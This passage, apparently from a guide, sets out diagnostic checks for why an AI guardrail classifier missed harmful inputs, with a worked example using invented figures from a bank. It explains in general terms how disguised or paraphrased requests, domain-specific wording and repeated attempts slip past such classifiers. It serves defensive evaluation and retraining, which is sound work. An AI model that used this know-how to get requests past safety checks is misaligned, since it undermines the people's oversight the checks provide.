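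2. **Does the classifier catch the plain version?** Someone rewrites the request directly while keeping its meaning. If the classifier catches the plain version, the disguise caused the miss. If it doesn't, the content is the more likely problem. Several rewrites are better than one, because guardrails can give different scores to paraphrases of the same text. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found this in three small guardrails and made their scores more consistent with further training.

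3. **Does the attack postdate the training data?** If so, the classifier's age is a possible cause. If the disguise is older than the data, the training set probably lacked enough examples of it. As in a time-split test, the relevant date is when the technique first appeared.

4. **Does the harm depend on a term or rule specific to the domain?** The operator can replace a technical term with an everyday explanation. If the classifier then flags the request, it needs examples with that vocabulary. If the request breaks only a local rule, the operator has to add that rule to the policy or the training data.

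5. **Was the score just below the threshold?** The useful test is whether the classifier would catch the input at the lowest threshold that keeps false positives within the limit. If it would, recalibration may be enough. Thresholds don't always carry over to new formats. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence level at which their classifier would decide at least 80% of development examples itself and refer the rest for review. On unfamiliar formats, a version without special calibration training decided only 34–42%.

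6. **How many attempts did it take?** A miss on the first attempt points to a weakness that ordinary tests should have found. If the attacker succeeded only after many blocked attempts, limits on repeated requests and more adaptive testing may help.

A classifier can fail on a single input for several reasons. For example, someone might disguise a request about a specialised subject in a new way, and the classifier might handle both the disguise and the subject poorly. The suspected causes suggest what to change, and a controlled comparison can then show whether the change works.

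### A worked example

Suppose a bank has collected 100 inputs recorded as misses. Its guardrail is 14 months old, and the team is considering a newer one. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the classifier give a label? | 94 yes, 6 no |
| Do reviewers agree that the input is harmful? | 82 of the 94 |
| Does the classifier catch the plain version? | 50 of the 82 |
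| Does the disguise postdate the training data? | 14 of those 50 |
| Is the problem specific to banking? | 26 of the 32 missed even in plain form, and 24 of the 36 with older disguises |
| Would the lowest acceptable threshold catch the input? | 9 of the 82 |
| Did it take more than three attempts? | 11 of the 82 |

For the 36 inputs with older disguises, the team applies the same disguises to general harmful requests. In 24 cases, the classifier catches both the disguised general request and the plain banking request but misses the disguised banking request. These misses show an interaction between disguise and domain that testing either one alone would not have revealed.

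The team can now estimate how many of the 82 real misses each remedy could address. Training on recent attacks would cover at most 14, and stricter limits on repeated attempts would cover at most 11. Banking examples could help with 50 (61%), of which 26 were missed in plain form and 24 only when disguised. With a random sample of 82, the margin of error is about 11 points, so banking is still clearly the largest problem.

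The team first lowers the threshold to the acceptable limit, which catches nine of the inputs without retraining. It also changes the system to send any input with no label to a second classifier. It then retrains the existing guardrail instead of buying a newer one. The training data pairs each plain or disguised banking request with a matching harmless request.

To check whether the banking content itself helps, the team trains a second version with the same number of additional examples on general subjects. It tests both versions on new banking prompts at the same false-positive rate. If the banking version clearly catches more harmful prompts, the team releases it. If the two do equally well, the improvement probably came from the extra training, and the team needs to look again at the cause of the failure.
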